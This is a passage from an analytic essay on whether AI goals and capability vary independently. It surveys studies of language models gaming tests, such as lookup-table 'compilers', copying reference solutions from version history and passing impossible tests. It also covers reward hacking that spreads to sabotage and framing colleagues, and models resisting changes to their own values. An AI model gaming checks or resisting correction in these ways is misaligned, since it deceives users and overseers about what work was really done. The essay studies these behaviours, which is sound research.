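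A better test would put the question to the model earlier. In half the runs, the model would have to say whether its plan fitted the user's intention before carrying it out, and in the other half it would go straight ahead. If the question greatly reduced gaming, the model probably had the knowledge in the ordinary runs but didn't use it, and a reminder would be a simple remedy. If the model answered no and then gamed the task just as often, a lack of understanding could not be the explanation.

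### A missing goal or a weak one

METR says that o3 seems misaligned with its users' goals. This could mean that it doesn't have the goal of doing what users want, or that it has this goal but something else is stronger, as with a smoker who sincerely wants to quit.

o3 gamed only 0.7 percent of its runs on the larger set, which could reflect either a weak goal or a lack of opportunities, because METR doesn't estimate how many runs offered an exploit that o3 could find. If only one run in a hundred did, o3 took 70 percent of its opportunities, but if every run did, it passed up more than 99 percent of them.

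One of METR's tasks looks more like a case of habit. When given problems from a programming contest, models often assume that the answers are stored somewhere and write code to read them, even though no answers are there. METR counted this as gaming because training might have instilled the behaviour by rewarding it elsewhere. But a model that wanted a high score and wrongly believed that the answers were available would do the same. METR left another task out of some of its counts because of a similar ambiguity. Models kept using forbidden operations on it, and nobody could tell whether they were exploiting a weak scorer or had forgotten the rule.

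METR suggests that its tests are more like the settings where developers reward models for high scores than the settings where they train models to follow instructions. If so, o3 could have learned both to do what users want and to get the score by any means, with the setting determining which it does. That would explain why a model follows its users' intentions in ordinary conversation, as Barnett says, but ignores them when it can see a scoring function. This would be a failure of robustness in Kovarik's sense.

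But a habit alone can't explain the results of Højmark and colleagues, because their late checkpoint of o3 became much more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The same may not be true of METR's o3, which was a later version, because the checkpoint had no safety training.

If o3 lacks the intended goal, it combines broad ability and good understanding with some other goal, a combination developers can produce if the training version of the independence claim is right. If o3 has the intended goal but holds it weakly, then training can change how strongly a model holds a goal without changing how well the model understands it. That would also support the training version, but developers would only need to strengthen a goal the model already has.

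## What happens when capability or training is changed

The boat was one agent with one score, so its behavior can't show whether skill and goals vary independently. To test that, researchers would have to change one while holding the other fixed, and nobody has done this cleanly across a wide range of goals. Several studies have done part of this. Some give the same task to systems of different ability, and others start from one model and change its training or environment.

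### Larger agents with the same reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to vary capability deliberately. They used four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks and paired each with a true reward representing what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the proxies alone, using neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and then scored the agents on both rewards.

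In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that is joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop and stay on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car never arrived. The change came suddenly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues found that the true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and that the shift was sudden in four of those five cases.

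A bigger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, so the researchers also tried longer training, finer control of a car's acceleration, and more infection testing to inform the epidemic agent. Each of these eventually lowered the true reward, though the extra testing did so only slightly. In one version of Riverraid, however, they used a proxy that rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, and larger agents generally did better at the real game as well.

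Whether one of the five failures counts as a failure depends on whose preferences define the true reward. The larger insulin agents did more to protect the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the cost to a patient with little money, at 32 cents for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. A patient with good insurance would probably have preferred the larger agent.

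All the agents in a comparison trained on the same proxy, so they may all have had the same goal in Dung's modest sense. A small network rewarded for average speed merges because it hasn't found anything better, while a larger one finds a way to exploit the reward. Behaviour can therefore change with capability without the agents' goals necessarily changing. Since the statistical version of the independence claim is about goals, the study provides little evidence for or against it. It is better evidence that goals are hard to specify, because a proxy that works well for a weak agent can fail without warning for a stronger one.

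### Tests that no honest program can pass

The same difficulty affects any comparison of gaming rates. A system games a task only if it finds an exploit and then uses it, so

gaming rate = P(finds an exploit) × P(uses it, having found it).

Suppose a weak model finds an exploit in 10 percent of tasks and always uses it, while a strong model finds one in 80 percent and uses it half the time. The strong model then games 40 percent of tasks and the weak model 10 percent, even though the strong model is half as likely to use an exploit it finds.

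In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) reduced this problem by making a cheat easy to find. They altered the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written description. If the description implies that the answer is 2, for example, a test might demand 3. In "one-off" tasks they changed one expected answer, and in "conflicting" tasks they added a second test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to prioritize the description over the tests, so any pass counts as cheating and the ideal score is zero.

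GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, but on only 2.9 percent of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles. Across companies, models that did better on the original SWE-bench generally cheated more on the impossible version. But the trend didn't hold among three Claude models: Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

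Zhong and colleagues also gave the same models four different sets of instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent, and o3's from above 85 percent to 33 percent. The instructions had no statistically significant effect on the models' performance on the original, non-conflicting tasks. Few studies have measured ability and gaming together and found a significant change only in gaming.

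The models' goals may not have changed. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest were to stop and report any flawed test, which the model could do without cheating. A model whose goal was to follow instructions might therefore cheat under the loosest and not under the strictest. The wording also mattered much less on the SWE-bench tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 54 to 66 percent. An explicit option to hand the task back to a person had a larger effect there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

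### Rates that rise and then fall

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating in ordinary benchmarks. They had AI judges read the records of 3,810 successful attempts and count a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test in a way that affected its grade. Often the agent had found the reference solution in the project's version history.

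On the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, violations first rose steeply from one model release to the next.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Part of the fall could come from how Luo and colleagues chose tasks. They counted only passes, so a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it and drop out of the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67 percent to 11. More seriously, the models didn't all have the same access to version histories and the internet. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the figures as descriptions of what happened, not measurements of the models' characters.

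If violation rates reflected goals, this pattern would fit the statistical version quite well, since no one could have predicted from the next model's greater capability alone whether it would cheat more or less. But the developers may have changed how they trained the later models, or the test settings may have made cheating harder, and we can't tell which from the figures.

A different benchmark shows the opposite trend. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file reader to a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked whether the features worked together. The measure of reward hacking is

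gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger ones had smaller gaps. One agent plainly cheated by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table. But an agent that honestly built features and failed to make them work together would have a gap too. Zhao and colleagues are therefore measuring programming skill as well as gaming, so it isn't surprising that better programmers have smaller gaps.

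*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, advises against pooling rates from such different tests and does not infer a general effect of scale from them. That seems right. A steady rise or fall in gaming would count against the statistical version only if it came from the models' goals rather than their opportunities or instructions. All these models also come from a few companies with similar methods, so even a perfect trend might reflect those methods rather than how intelligence affects goals.

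### One starting model, different training

Comparing related models removes some of these differences. DeepSeek trained two models, V3 and R1-Zero, from the same base. V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), V3 gamed the tests 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. Pairs from other companies differed in the same direction. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o gamed the tests 0.9 percent of the time and its reasoning model o1 6.8 percent. But everything about the later training differed between V3 and R1-Zero, and that training can change a model's abilities as well as its conduct, so this comparison doesn't separate the two either.

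#### Installing an objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a language model about flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It went on to do other things that it had been taught would score highly, including some that its training had never rewarded. The researchers had deliberately chosen gaming as the objective, and they managed to install it in a model that already had broad abilities.

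For the training version, we would also need to know how this affected the model's abilities. According to *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), Marks and colleagues reported how often the model showed the intended behaviour, but not its general knowledge or conversation quality. Several other studies of this kind also omit this information.

Wang and colleagues found that training a model to give biased medical answers can considerably reduce its medical accuracy, but that much of the loss depends on the training method. They trained copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give answers such as choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian. On a scale where 100 means no change from the original model, copies that learned by imitating the biased answers scored 10 to 17 points lower in medical accuracy than copies that learned by comparing a preferred answer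 with a rejected one.

They also blended trained copies with the original model by averaging the numbers that make up each network:

blend = (1 − q) × original + q × trained copy.

For one copy with a bias about age, a blend with q at 0.8 gave the biased answer in roughly three quarters of the relevant cases, about as often as the fully trained copy, though its other abilities had moved back towards the original's. The bias weakened much more once q fell to 0.6. So a trait and general ability can interfere with each other in training and still be separable. This supports the training version only modestly, because a bias in answering exam questions is more like a habit than a final goal.

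#### When gaming spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about some ways to cheat on programming tests, or trained it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but didn't develop this wider misbehaviour.

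In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 problems built in the same way as ImpossibleBench. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also scored worse on a combination of ten measures of misconduct, one of which is whether the model, working as a trading assistant, frames a human colleague for breaking the law. In other runs, the researchers added the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to a prompt that made passing the tests the only goal. Those models also cheated, but they scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

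This comes fairly close to the experiment that the training version calls for. The models started out the same, were trained on the same tasks and cheated the same amount, but they behaved differently elsewhere depending on how the prompt described the cheating. But nobody had rewarded the models for framing colleagues, and that tendency came along with the cheating. Motives may therefore be tied to one another even if they aren't tied to capability, and a developer who trains one may get several others as well. That would make goals harder to specify without reducing the number of goals an intelligent system could have.

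Jose and Stastny then tried to protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Another set of documents, which said that AI systems that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences, worked as intended. Models trained on it and then taught to cheat appealed to consequences more often when answering ethical questions. The researchers conclude that documents on this scale could create a new association but couldn't remove an old one.

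Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to other misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models in a similar way and compared them with models given the same training with the cheats disabled. The models generally learned to cheat, at least when the prompt described the cheats, but the results for other misconduct were uneven. One small model framed its colleague in 65 percent of trials, though its average across all the tests was only 12.8 percent. The largest model showed little increase when it learned from prompts alone. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from their experiments with prompts that approve of cheating.

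None of this work settles whether capability stayed the same. Jose and Stastny measured cheating, misconduct and what the models believed about cheating, but their main results include no before-and-after test of general ability. Golechha and colleagues also report results on cheating, misconduct and the models' written reasoning. Neither team mentions a before-and-after test of ability when describing Anthropic's study.

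#### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did measure capability, and it is the closest study so far to a direct test of the training version. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only the material about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text with an extra 1 percent of invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

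They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, such as building a successor loyal to the model's developers or one loyal to the model itself. The figures below were measured before any further training.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
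| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training a model on documents about well-behaved AI lowered its average score on seven common tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Its rate of misaligned choices fell by 36 points on topics the documents covered and by 34 on topics they didn't. Much of the difference remained after the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

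So Tice and colleagues changed the models' apparent values a great deal with little loss of ability, which is good evidence for the training version over a limited range. The models answered questions with two options and didn't act on their choices. A model could learn to predict good behavior from an AI in a story without acquiring any goal of its own. The experiment also compared only better and worse versions of an AI assistant, rather than an assistant and a collector of sand. And the models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether larger models would lose more ability.

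### The same model with different teammates

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave tasks from ImpossibleBench to 20,111 AI agents in 17 experiments and forbade cheating in all of them. The models' weights, the numbers fixed by training, stayed the same throughout.

Agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's work. An automatic check labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the faulty tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

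Vaid considers two explanations: the label may act as permission, or the record may simply show agents a method that works. Some results support the first. Among agents working alone with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, which suggests that having a method matters too.

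Cheating carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. So the increase came mostly from what the agent had just read in the conversation.

These experiments don't test the training version, because nothing was trained. Vaid also didn't measure ability before and after. The weights couldn't change, but a working example may have helped an agent that couldn't have found the cheat alone. The experiments do show how much a model's behavior can change while its weights stay the same. An agent that cheats 7 percent of the time alone and 94 percent of the time with other agents needn't have changed its final goal. It may always have wanted to do whatever the people running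 the system would accept, and then learned something new about what they would accept.

Models also responded very differently to the same situation. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. If this difference comes from the models' goals, then, as the statistical version predicts, we can infer little about whether a model will join in from its being among the most capable. But the ranking may depend on the test. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

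### Whether capable models come to prefer the same things

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report what looks like direct evidence against the statistical version. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From each model's choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. A model may answer differently when asked again, so they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

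P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

These utilities predicted choices better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Stronger models were less likely to have circular preferences, in which they prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular. Stronger models also had more similar utilities.

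If this is right, the statistical version is false for the language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, because knowing that a model is capable would help predict what it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is pretraining on overlapping data, so the result needn't mean that intelligence leads to particular goals. On this explanation, models agree more as they learn the same data better, and they might have agreed on something else if they had been trained on different data. The experiments of Tice and colleagues, who changed the pretraining data, are consistent with this.

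The models also didn't converge on values that most people would endorse. In GPT-4o's preferences, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. Larger models' preferences were more strongly against gaining power by force, but also more strongly against having their own values changed. The shared preferences weren't fixed, though. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and this reduced its political bias even in cases outside the training.

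One weakness of the method is that less capable models give more erratic answers, which alone would make their utilities look different from one another. Suppose two models value everything identically, but random errors add as much variance to each set of estimates as the real values do. The correlation between their estimates would be 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. If the error variance shrank to a ninth of the real variance, the correlation would be 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 0.9. The models would appear to converge even though their values had been the same from the start.

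It is also unclear how much the stated preferences guide behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the method on seven newer models. The estimated utilities predicted new pairwise choices with 94 percent accuracy on average, but the paper reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. A model could therefore say very consistently that it prefers an outcome without working to bring it about.

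Consistency between separate outcomes is also a fairly weak test. A model might rank a parrot above a goldfish every time but show no stable preference between one parrot and five. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a harder test, turning outcomes from the original list into ladders of seven versions, with the relevant feature stronger at each step. A model that really valued the feature should prefer the higher steps.

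### A direct test of the training version

A direct test would vary the goal and the capability separately and measure both. Researchers could take pretrained models of three sizes and train copies of each towards very different goals, such as helping users, pleasing an automatic grader, or something pointless like collecting as many copies of a particular poem as possible. All the models would get the same amount of training in the same varied computer environment, where even the poem collectors could benefit from learning to search, write programs and negotiate.

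The researchers would have to measure ability carefully, because a model with an odd goal might not try hard at an ordinary exam. They could offer each model a reward that fits its goal, such as a copy of the poem for every problem it solves. To check the goals, they could move the poem to unfamiliar websites after training, as in the imagined test that moved the boat's targets.

Two invented sets of results show what to look for.

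| Size of model | Ability of copies that help users | Poem collectors, if goals and ability are separable | Poem collectors, if the goal limits ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Medium | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| Large | 80 | 78 | 49 |

The small models give nearly the same result in both cases, so an experiment at one model size could easily mislead. If the goal limits ability, the gap between the two cases should grow as models become more capable.

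The researchers would also need many runs. If scores varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs for each goal would give a 95 percent interval of about 3 points either way for the difference between two goals. The experiment then couldn't reliably distinguish no effect from a loss of 2 points. A single run in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a powerful chip, so repeating everything from scratch would be expensive. But they found that changing only the last tenth of the training before the assistant stage gave most of the benefit, which means many of the runs could start from a shared model.

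But starting from a shared model makes the test easier to pass, since most of the ability is there before anyone chooses a goal. People who think goals and capability develop together would want a second version in which training towards each goal begins early and supplies much of the ability. They would also want to know whether further training for ability alone changes an existing goal. This could well happen, since OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its grader during training of that kind.

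The same experiment could measure how hard goals are to specify if the researchers also counted how many copies ended up with the intended goal, separately from the ability scores. Suppose every copy stayed equally capable, but half of the intended poem collectors had learned to please whoever counted the poems. The training version would have passed its test, even though the researchers had often failed to give the models the goal they meant.
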